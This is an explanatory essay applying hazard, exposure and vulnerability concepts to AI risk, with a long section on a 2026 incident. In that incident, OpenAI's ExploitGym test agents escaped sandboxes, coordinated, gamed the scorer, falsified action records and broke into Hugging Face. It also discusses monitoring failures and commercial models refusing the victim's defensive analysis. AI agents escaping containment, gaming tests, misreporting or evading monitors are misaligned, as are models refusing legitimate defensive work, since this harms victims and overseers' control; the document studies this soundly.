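The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested what happens when both sides use the same definition. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and it published the results in 2024. The worried group were all experts on AI or related risks. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, and two were experts.

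FRI defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

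At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, still more than a hundredfold apart. Some of that small change did not come from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

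The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which FRI took as moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause their disagreement. They differed over how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found, whether AI systems would show certain dangerous abilities by 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

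This limits what better vocabulary can do. If one person puts the probability of a carefully defined event at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%, both are already making risk claims, and sorting their statements into hazards, threats and risks won't bring their estimates closer together.

Scholars in other fields don't always change their minds in adversarial collaborations either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of those who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

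The choice of question still made a big difference to how far apart the groups seemed. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population and very low wellbeing. The median answers were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Both the outcomes and the time span had changed, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Depending on the question they cited, a journalist could accurately report that the groups were far apart or that they nearly agreed. Even the label "sceptic" could mislead, since one sceptic wrote that their side would consider a 1% risk high.

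FRI's participants were also unusual because they spent weeks together with a written definition, which would have cleared up many disagreements about what words mean before the final forecasts. People arguing on social media have neither the weeks together nor the definition, so more of their disagreement may be about words.

#### Arguments in public

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked at less controlled conversations. Their September 2026 revision covers 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often cover technology. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, then paired optimists with pessimists.

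For each pair, the models first judged whether one speaker could hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the underlying disagreement and classified it as one about present facts, forecasts, causes, values or definitions.

| Topic | Pairs whose conclusions conflict | Disagreements about causes | Disagreements about forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82% | 40% | 26% |
| Jobs | 37% | 38% | 48% |
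| Human relationships | 26% | 42% | 11% |

For existential risk, present facts account for another 19% and values for 11%, which leaves about 4% for definitions. The guests therefore seem to disagree mainly about what will happen and why. The first column suggests that they talk past each other more on other topics. In about three-quarters of the pairs on relationships, an optimist and a pessimist could both be right, for example because one says that chatbots relieve loneliness and the other says that human company is better.

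However, the 4% does not measure confusion between hazard and risk. A guest who treats a demonstration as proof of a high risk hasn't offered a definition, so the models would probably classify the resulting disagreement as one about causes or forecasts. The models also had to infer about 40% of the definitions in the whole collection because speakers didn't state them.

The 82% may be too high as well. One of the study's conflicting pairs is LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A risk can be small even if nobody can guarantee safety, but these two do disagree about its size. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

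Two people checked 200 of the arguments the models extracted and had no reservations about 196. That supports the extraction, but not the later step of deciding what each pair disagreed about. The finding is more convincing because FRI reached a similar one with people who could respond.

#### Experts who don't know the terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives more reason to think that terminology matters. It reports a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, which doesn't match the results.) Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed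 that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was fairly weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could explain the correlation. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, all before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

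Field also tried to change the experts' minds by giving each of them one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. A short reading is also a weak test of what months of study might do.

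Two other answers show how easily a survey of this kind can mislead. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention and still be smaller than people say. But a reporter who saw only one of the answers could call the experts alarmed or dismissive, depending on which one it was.

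## Choosing which part of a risk to reduce

Separating a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability helps people decide how to reduce it. Nobody can stop the hazard of a volcanic eruption, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing permits to build on the slopes, and reduce vulnerability by building shelters and planning an evacuation.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, apply this approach from disaster research to AI. They argue that the EU AI Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity isn't enough for assessing and reducing the risks of AI, though they don't reject it. Splitting a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability shows where somebody could intervene.

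The three examples each have a different main cause for concern. For a program that looks for skin cancer, the main concern is the hazard, because a missed tumour can kill, even if the program may be more accurate than a doctor. For recommender systems, which choose the videos and adverts people see online, the main concern is exposure. They rarely do one person serious harm, but they influence almost everyone on the largest platforms, so worries about privacy, addiction and manipulation apply on a huge scale. For social robots that look after older people or teach children with autism, the main concern is vulnerability. The robots mostly make social mistakes, such as misreading an emotion, and they work in small, controlled settings, but their users are easier to harm than most people.

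Suppose the cancer program examines 1,000 people with cancer each year and misses the disease in 5% of them, or 50 people. In 40% of those cases nobody finds the tumour in time, so 20 patients come to serious harm. Halving the share of cancers the program misses would cut that number to 10, and so would adding a follow-up appointment that halved the share of missed tumours found too late.

Reducing exposure to one hazard can increase exposure to a worse one. Examining only half as many people would also cut the number harmed to 10 among those examined, but the other half would still need a diagnosis. If they saw doctors who miss 8% of cancers, 16 of them would come to harm, for a total of 26.

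Bans on asbestos and limits on using language models for medical diagnosis both reduce exposure, in the terms used here, though Zanotti and colleagues describe them as ways to reduce a hazard. Asbestos in a locked warehouse could still cause cancer, and a patient who gets around the limits will still get the same wrong answer from the model. A restriction works only while people follow it, but a model that no longer makes the mistake is safer for everyone who uses it.

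General-purpose AI systems are harder to deal with because nobody can list their uses in advance. ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch in 2022. Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing such systems to a limited number of people first and watching what happens, although they admit that a small trial can miss a lot. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing a case. A trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance, but the system would seriously harm about three of them. Some effects, such as a change in how schools have to set exams, might not appear in any trial because they depend on nearly everybody having the system.

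### Matching research to the parts of a risk

Hendrycks uses the same three parts to organise AI safety research. In his scheme, research on alignment or control reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Training an agent not to cheat when it gets stuck would count as alignment, and training an assistant to ignore instructions hidden in a web page would count as robustness.

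Monitoring fits this scheme least well because it reduces harm only if someone responds, just as a smoke alarm protects people only if they wake up and leave. Suppose an AI agent starts to do something harmful 100 times a year. A monitor flags 90 of these cases, and staff stop half of those, or 45, in time. If the monitor flagged 99 and staff still stopped half, they would stop only four or five more. If staff instead stopped 90% of the original 90, they would stop 81.

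Hendrycks's classification therefore works if "monitoring" includes people who respond by keeping the system away from whatever it could harm. But they could respond in other ways. A developer who discovers before release that a model has a hidden goal could retrain it, which reduces the hazard. A hospital that learns quickly about a wrong diagnosis could treat the patient sooner, which makes the harm less severe. Monitoring is probably better classed as a source of information that helps people change any part of a risk.

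Robustness makes some parties less vulnerable but not others. An assistant that ignores hidden instructions is less vulnerable to attackers, and so is the user whose mail it handles. But the robustness of an AI agent doesn't protect a company whose servers the agent attacks. The company needs better security, which fits more naturally under systemic safety, the fourth research area in Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier paper. The scheme is still a useful reminder that alignment is only one way to make AI less risky, but work in a given area doesn't always change the part of the risk it is matched with.

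### Whether existential risk research neglects vulnerability

Some critics think that researchers who study existential risk concentrate on hazards and neglect vulnerability and exposure. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) write in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that these researchers often describe a catastrophe as a single event that leads directly to extinction, such as a nuclear war or the release of a misaligned AI. A "boring" apocalypse might instead be a long decline in harvests, trade and government, with no event that people would recognise as the start. In a later book chapter, Liu and colleagues say that focusing only on preventing hazards is unnecessarily narrow, and ask researchers to also study the vulnerabilities and exposures of human societies.

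*Governing Boring Apocalypses* warns that reducing direct hazards could indirectly make humanity more susceptible to catastrophe. For example, a government might move all advanced AI development to one heavily guarded site. This could make accidents less likely, but if the whole economy came to depend on that site, a fire there would be a national disaster.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp likewise call for the field to broaden its methods. In the 2024 version, they criticise the field's "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment", apparently using "threat" for any danger, and say that such methods push the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction. They also worry about "response risk", the chance that researchers recommend measures that do more harm than good.

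How researchers define existential risk may add to the problem. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition leaves out global disasters that humanity could endure, however much suffering they cause. A famine that killed a third of the world's population might not count, although it could leave the survivors much less able to deal with a pandemic ten years later. Disaster planners have started to connect these subjects. According to the newsletter post *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report from the UN's disaster office looked for hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

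However, some hazards would overwhelm any preparations. Stores of food might carry people through the cold years after a huge volcanic eruption, but they would be little use against an AI system far more capable than humanity and trying to get rid of it, because the system could find the stores. If such a system is possible, not building it may be the only reliable protection.

Disaster planners concentrate on exposure and vulnerability partly because they can't prevent hazards such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. AI developers can change their systems or decide not to build them, so it is reasonable for AI researchers to spend more of their effort on the hazard than disaster planners do.

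Vulnerability still matters, because an AI system would have to pass through many stages before it became unstoppable. Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that power-seeking systems would go on to disempower humanity if they had already done $1 trillion of damage. Halving that figure, perhaps with better security for power grids and banks, would cut his estimate of the total risk from about 5% to 2.6%. Halving his probability that alignment is difficult would have the same effect. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that vulnerability belongs in the analysis, but how much funding it should get depends on which figure is cheaper to halve.

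### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent has to exploit a specific software weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

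Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

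#### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and harm

The hazard was a group of agents that were good at hacking and kept looking for unauthorised ways to pass the test when they couldn't solve their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a main cause was agents trying to look up solutions online. METR found that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

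Both accounts describe proxy gaming, but they suggest different remedies. Keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop agents that already have the flags and are trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

OpenAI's training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows that agents increasingly probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways during one of the model's training runs. The agents also count as a threat in the sense used here, because they worked to override other people's controls and tried new routes when the old ones failed.

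Hugging Face's exposure came from a gap in the agents' isolation. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI had connected their sandboxes to a shared internal service that could reach the internet. The scale of the test also made contact more likely, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them work for far longer than its customers' agents can. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the others.

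The vulnerability was a combination of unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and login details that some of its users had left publicly accessible on the internet. The flaws in OpenAI's shared service contributed to Hugging Face's *exposure* because they let the agents out. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems, and the same flaws would count as vulnerability in an estimate of the harm to OpenAI. An analyst therefore has to decide whose harm to estimate before classifying the causes.

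The harm to Hugging Face seems limited, considering how far the agents got. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached any customer data. It had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and keys, and pay for outside investigators.

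Hugging Face coped fairly well, partly because it used AI to detect the attack and analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. But the commercial models it first tried refused to help with the analysis, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The safeguards made the commercial models less hazardous but also made it harder for a victim to respond, which is a small example of the side effect that Liu and colleagues describe. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards.

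#### Which change would have mattered most

OpenAI could have removed the 198 of 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Removing them might have prevented most of the cheating in this test, but it would also have removed the hardest questions from a test of the models' limits. The tendency to break rules when stuck would have remained, since it had already appeared in training in May, when agents could not get files they needed.

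OpenAI could also have given the agents the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT. In an experiment after the incident, this made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied during the incident, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, because a single agent could find a way in and share it.

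Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do. So would stopping the tests, which OpenAI had several chances to do:

- In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing both. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
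- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, fixed some of the flaws and let the tests resume on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents found another way to communicate, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

The most important step would probably have been to stop the tests in June and restart them only after somebody had worked out how the agents were communicating. This needed no new technology, and OpenAI already had the information. It is easier to see this in hindsight, since security teams get many alerts and most don't lead to anything like this. But OpenAI itself says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same criticism.

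The incident also tests Hendrycks's link between monitoring and exposure. OpenAI says its newer monitors, which read an agent's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes down as it works), would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been useful, but the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not reduce Hugging Face's exposure.

#### What OpenAI changed afterwards

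The table sorts the main changes that OpenAI had made or announced by 26 August 2026.

| Part of the risk | Changes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within the original task |
| Exposure | Stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation; removal of the shared service; much less internet access; the research model locked away; a pause in some training |
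| Vulnerability | Automated searches for flaws in OpenAI's own systems; a report of one flaw to the company that makes the shared service |
| Any part, through a faster response | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and tests for the most capable models; round-the-clock alerts; clearer rules about who can stop a run |

Locking away the research model counts as reducing exposure because the model would be just as hazardous if somebody ran it again. Most of the fast-acting changes also reduce exposure. This makes sense after an accident, because a company can disconnect a network in a day, while retraining a model takes longer and may not work.

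The new response rules address the failure in June most directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour is much better than two weeks, but it is still a long time for agents that exchanged an average of 500 to 600 messages an hour in July. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

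The monitors also depend on what the agents write down. METR found that agents readily falsified the record of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked results, all apparently from small trials. If a later model learned to disguise its reasoning too, that would both increase the hazard and make the monitors less effective. The improvements in training and monitoring are therefore not independent layers of protection.

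OpenAI could test whether retraining has reduced the hazard by giving the retrained model impossible tasks in a truly isolated sandbox and counting how often it tries to get out. It would be better if outsiders ran this test. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes, so the figures about what would have prevented the attack come from OpenAI alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes.

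Few of OpenAI's changes make other companies less vulnerable. Hugging Face reduced its own vulnerability by fixing the flaws, replacing its credentials and arranging for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Better sandboxes at OpenAI will not protect anyone from a criminal who runs one of those models on his own computer, but fixing a company's flaws makes it harder to attack, whoever runs the agents.

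## When a hazard is reason enough to act

A regulator taking a *hazard-based* approach can restrict a product as soon as it learns that the product could cause serious harm. A *risk-based* regulator first estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. European chemicals law uses both, and regulators, companies and campaigners have argued for decades about which should come first. AI developers now face much the same choice.

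### Two kinds of rule in chemicals law

Both kinds of rule take exposure into account, but at different times, according to the European Commission's *Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation (excluding REACH)* (2019). In a specific risk assessment, officials estimate the exposure for each substance and each use. Under what the Commission calls *generic risk considerations*, lawmakers consider exposure once, when they write the law, and a hazardous property then triggers a restriction automatically. For example, EU law bans substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm from cosmetics, with strict exceptions. Officials don't have to measure how much of a particular face cream people use, because lawmakers already knew that people put cosmetics on their skin.

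A hazard-based rule includes a rough judgement about risk. The Commission finds such rules mostly where exposure is widespread or hard to control, where children or other vulnerable people come into contact with the substance, where the effects are severe, or where scientists can't identify a safe dose.

Pesticide law mixes the two approaches. The table gives some of the conditions for approving an active ingredient under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), as originally adopted.

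| Property or effect | Rule |
|---|---|
| Known or presumed to cause mutations | No approval |
| Known or presumed to cause cancer or reproductive harm | No approval unless people's exposure is negligible |
| Lasts a long time, builds up in living things and travels long distances | No approval |
| Harms wildlife | Approval only if a risk assessment finds the risk acceptable |
| Harms honeybees | Approval only if exposure is negligible or colonies suffer no unacceptable effects |

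The third row involves no estimate of harm. A substance counts as long-lasting if, for instance, half of it takes more than two months to break down in water. If it also meets the other two criteria, regulators can't approve it, however little farmers would use.

The exception for carcinogens covers products that people use in closed systems, as long as residues on food stay below a default limit. Regulators can also give some substances that fail these tests up to five years' approval if nothing else will control a serious danger to crops.

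### The arguments for each approach

ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, makes the case for hazard-based rules in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026). It argues that specific risk assessments are slow and expensive and need data that rarely exist. An assessor would have to know how much of a chemical reaches factory workers, customers and waste sites, but authorities often don't know where companies use it. People also come into contact with many chemicals at once, and some chemicals may have no safe dose.

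ChemSec's main example is bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics that manufacturers used in baby bottles. In 2006 the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It cut the limit by a factor of 10 in 2015 and by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, when its experts concluded that consumers of all ages were at risk. People went on using the plastic while the limit fell roughly 200,000-fold over 17 years.

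This case shows that an official estimate can be wrong by far more than anyone expects. It doesn't show how often that happens, because ChemSec chose it to make a point. Dan Jørgensen, a politician on the European Parliament's environment committee, argued more generally in *How Chemicals Are Regulated in the European Union* (2011) that regulators can't always calculate risks exactly, because uncertainty is normal.

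Jørgensen was replying to the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt. For *Risk versus Hazard* (2011), Löfstedt interviewed 45 regulators, policymakers and industry representatives, and found no clear consensus on when to use each approach. Practice differed between countries, with Britain more risk-based than Sweden, and even between agencies in the same country.

Löfstedt prefers risk assessment. *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate* (Chakraborty, 2012) reports his argument that hazard-based rules leave out how likely harm really is and could lead to bans on petrol, cars and even computers. Dave Bench, then chief scientist of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, added that regulators can often reduce a risk by controlling exposure, and that avoiding one risk altogether may expose people to others.

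A flame retardant, one of the chemicals Löfstedt studied, illustrates Bench's second point. Suppose its use in furniture prevents 40 deaths from fire a year. A ban would raise total deaths by 30 a year if the chemical's toxicity kills 10 people a year, but lower them by 60 if it kills 100. The chemical is equally toxic in both cases, so a rule based on its toxicity would treat them the same way.

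The House of Lords faced a similar question in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), after a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit somebody in a nearby road. It rejected the claim for damages. According to Chakraborty, the judges held that it wasn't enough to show that a ball might leave the ground and injure someone, and that the claimant had to show a greater probability. This rule is a poor guide to harms that nobody can repair. It is sensible for cricket because the worst case is one injured person and the club can build a higher fence afterwards.

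ChemSec claims that there is no example of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on harmful chemicals. But excessive caution is hard to notice, because when a ban keeps a useful product off the market, nobody can identify the people the product would have helped.

The better approach depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Say a regulator has found 100 hazardous substances, of which 10 would do serious harm in practice, but finding out which 10 will take five years of assessments. Each harmful substance does $40 million of damage a year, and each of the other 90 is worth $3 million a year to its users.

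- If the regulator allows all 100 during the assessments, the harmful ones do 10 × $40 million × 5 = $2 billion of damage.
- If it bans all 100 during the assessments, users lose 90 × $3 million × 5 = $1.35 billion.

The temporary ban is better here, but if the harmless substances were worth $5 million a year each, it would cost $2.25 billion and be worse. A permanent ban with no assessments would keep costing users $270 million a year. A hazard can therefore be a good reason to act first, even if the final decision should be based on a risk assessment. Löfstedt himself noted in *Risk versus hazard*, his slides for a talk about bisphenol A, that the two approaches aren't mutually exclusive, since an assessor has to understand the hazard before estimating the risk.

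The argument continues in Europe. In 2020 the Commission proposed extending the generic approach to all the most harmful chemicals, and it planned to revise REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. It dropped the revision in April 2026, as the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. The commissioner responsible said companies needed legal certainty. That is a reason not to reopen the law, but it doesn't show which approach protects people better.

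### Capability thresholds are hazard triggers

Most leading AI developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that these frameworks most often use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer adds safeguards. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

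A capability threshold is a hazard trigger because it depends on what a model can do, not on how likely anyone is to be harmed. Like the lawmakers who wrote the cosmetics rules, the developer considered exposure in advance. It expects many strangers to use the model and some to misuse it.

Developers use capability thresholds largely for practical reasons. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. A developer can test a model's hacking ability in its own laboratory before release. To estimate the risk, it would also need to know how many criminals will use the model, how often safeguards will fail and how well victims can defend themselves.

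In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The designation describes a hazard, not the probability that somebody will use Astra to attack a hospital. OpenAI still released the model, with classifiers that are supposed to block cyberattacks. This decision resembles the exception for carcinogenic pesticides, since OpenAI allowed a hazardous product but tried to limit exposure to its most dangerous abilities. The pesticide exception is stricter because it requires closed systems or other conditions that exclude human contact, whereas a classifier lets through any attack it fails to recognise.

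Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 in the model's *system card*. It reports that the model reached a capability threshold, and it rates the risk from misalignment separately. This keeps capability apart from propensity, but readers of any such rating should still check whether it gives a probability and a severity, or only a word such as "low".

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, draws the distinction more formally. It lists *systemic risks* separately from their *sources*. The risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The sources include a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and its circumstances, such as the tools it can use and how many people use it. "Source" is therefore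 a wider term than "hazard", because it also covers exposure, such as the number of users.

Developers who sign the Code have to work out how the sources of risk could lead to harm and decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. But the Code lets them define their risk tiers by capability alone, with propensities and risk estimates optional. A developer can therefore still use a hazard trigger to make the final decision, even though the rules separate hazard from risk.

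#### What a capability threshold can miss

A capability threshold doesn't depend on exposure. A model on a guarded server and a copy that anyone can download have the same capabilities, but the downloadable copy is much riskier because its developer can't monitor it or take it back.

Tests can also miss a capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can do something dangerous, and the tests would reveal this 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing, and they never raise false alarms, the remaining chance is:

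*(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%*

This is much lower than 20%, but it may still be too high if the capability could kill thousands of people. The figure would be higher for a model that hides its abilities during tests.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of *safety cases*, the structured arguments that developers use to show that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. They find that safety cases for advanced AI often rest on the developer's failure to find problems shortly before release. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they rely mainly on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the chance of an accident. In one AI example, the claim that a system poses *no risk* of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. At most, such tests support the claim that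 the evaluators didn't find that hazard.

### Thresholds for risk itself

A *risk threshold* is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, but harder to apply. They recommend that developers set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

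Here is how that might work with invented figures. A government decides that a model may add at most $10 million a year to the cost of cyberattacks. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The largest acceptable increase in their success rate is then:

*$10 million / (1,000 × $1 million) = 0.01, or one percentage point*

The developer would run trials to find the hacking-test score that corresponds to a one-point increase in the success rate, and make that score its capability threshold. If a new model raises the success rate by eight points, it adds $80 million a year in damage, so safeguards would have to prevent at least 87.5% of that. If criminals later make 5,000 attempts a year, the same model adds $400 million, and the safeguards would have to prevent 97.5%. A developer that never revisited its calculation would keep using the old threshold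 and safeguards even though the risk was five times as high.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of reasoning in the frameworks of 12 developers. They wanted each developer to state the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and to match each capability threshold with the level of safeguards a model would need on reaching it. The developer would use a risk model to explain why those safeguards were enough.

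An assessment of AI developers' safety frameworks scored them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one developer lowered its standards, others could follow.

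These scores measure what the developers had promised in writing, not how carefully they behaved. They also depend on the choice of criteria, which are based on earlier work led by one of the reviewers, Siméon Campos. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests that scores are low partly because nobody yet knows how to do that analysis well.

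The law may also give developers a reason to stay vague. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. A framework that says the developer "may consider" a pause is much harder to violate than one that promises a pause at a stated level of risk. Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most of the frameworks, including in passages about pausing development.

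### Acting without an estimate

The case for acting on a hazard alone is strongest when people couldn't undo the harm. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, but people would have little chance to learn from an accident that killed most of humanity. Smaller steps can also be irreversible. For example, a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

New technologies also often have no record from which to estimate a probability. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI ranged from 0.1% to 40%, depending on his assumptions. A government that insisted on a reliable figure before acting might wait for decades, and in the meantime it would in effect have chosen to allow the technology.

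The third reason is speed. If a dangerous capability doubled every four months, by the end of a year-long risk assessment the newest models would be eight times as capable as the one the assessors started with. A test for a particular capability might take days.

The best argument against acting on hazards alone is that almost anything could count as a hazard. A spreadsheet program, for example, might conceivably help terrorists plan an attack that starts a nuclear war. If severity alone justified action, governments would have to restrict spreadsheets and would have no way to tell which imagined catastrophe to deal with first. Treating the worst catastrophes as infinitely bad makes this problem worse.

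Doing nothing, or delaying, also has hazards. A model that can find security flaws could help criminals, but delaying it could leave hospitals with flaws it would have found. After the attack on Hugging Face, the safeguards on commercial models hindered the company's own investigators. The *precautionary principle* is the idea that people should guard against serious harm even without proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of it forbid every option, including inaction.

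These objections defeat a rule of acting on every conceivable catastrophe. They are much weaker against a rule that requires evidence of the hazard and limits the response. The following conditions draw partly on the Commission's list for chemicals, though they don't come from any standard. A hazard alone is a good reason to act when all five hold:

1. Somebody has demonstrated the hazard and can explain how it would lead to a specific, severe harm.
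2. People could not easily stop the harm once it began, or repair it afterwards.
3. Exposure would be widespread or hard to control.
4. A useful estimate of the risk would arrive too late.
5. The response is worth its cost even if the probability of harm is at the low end of the plausible range, and it ends on a stated date or when a stated condition is met.

The first condition excludes the spreadsheet. The second excludes most office assistants, even after Anthropic's blackmail experiment, because an employer can switch off an assistant that misbehaves and usually repair the harm. Such a product needs an ordinary risk assessment. A downloadable model that had been shown to help untrained people make a dangerous virus would meet the first three conditions and probably the fourth. Whether the developer should withhold it without a risk estimate would then depend on what would be lost by withholding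 it.

Only the fifth condition involves probability. It does not require a full estimate, because the decision-maker needs to know only whether the probability is above a certain level.

### Whether to delay a release

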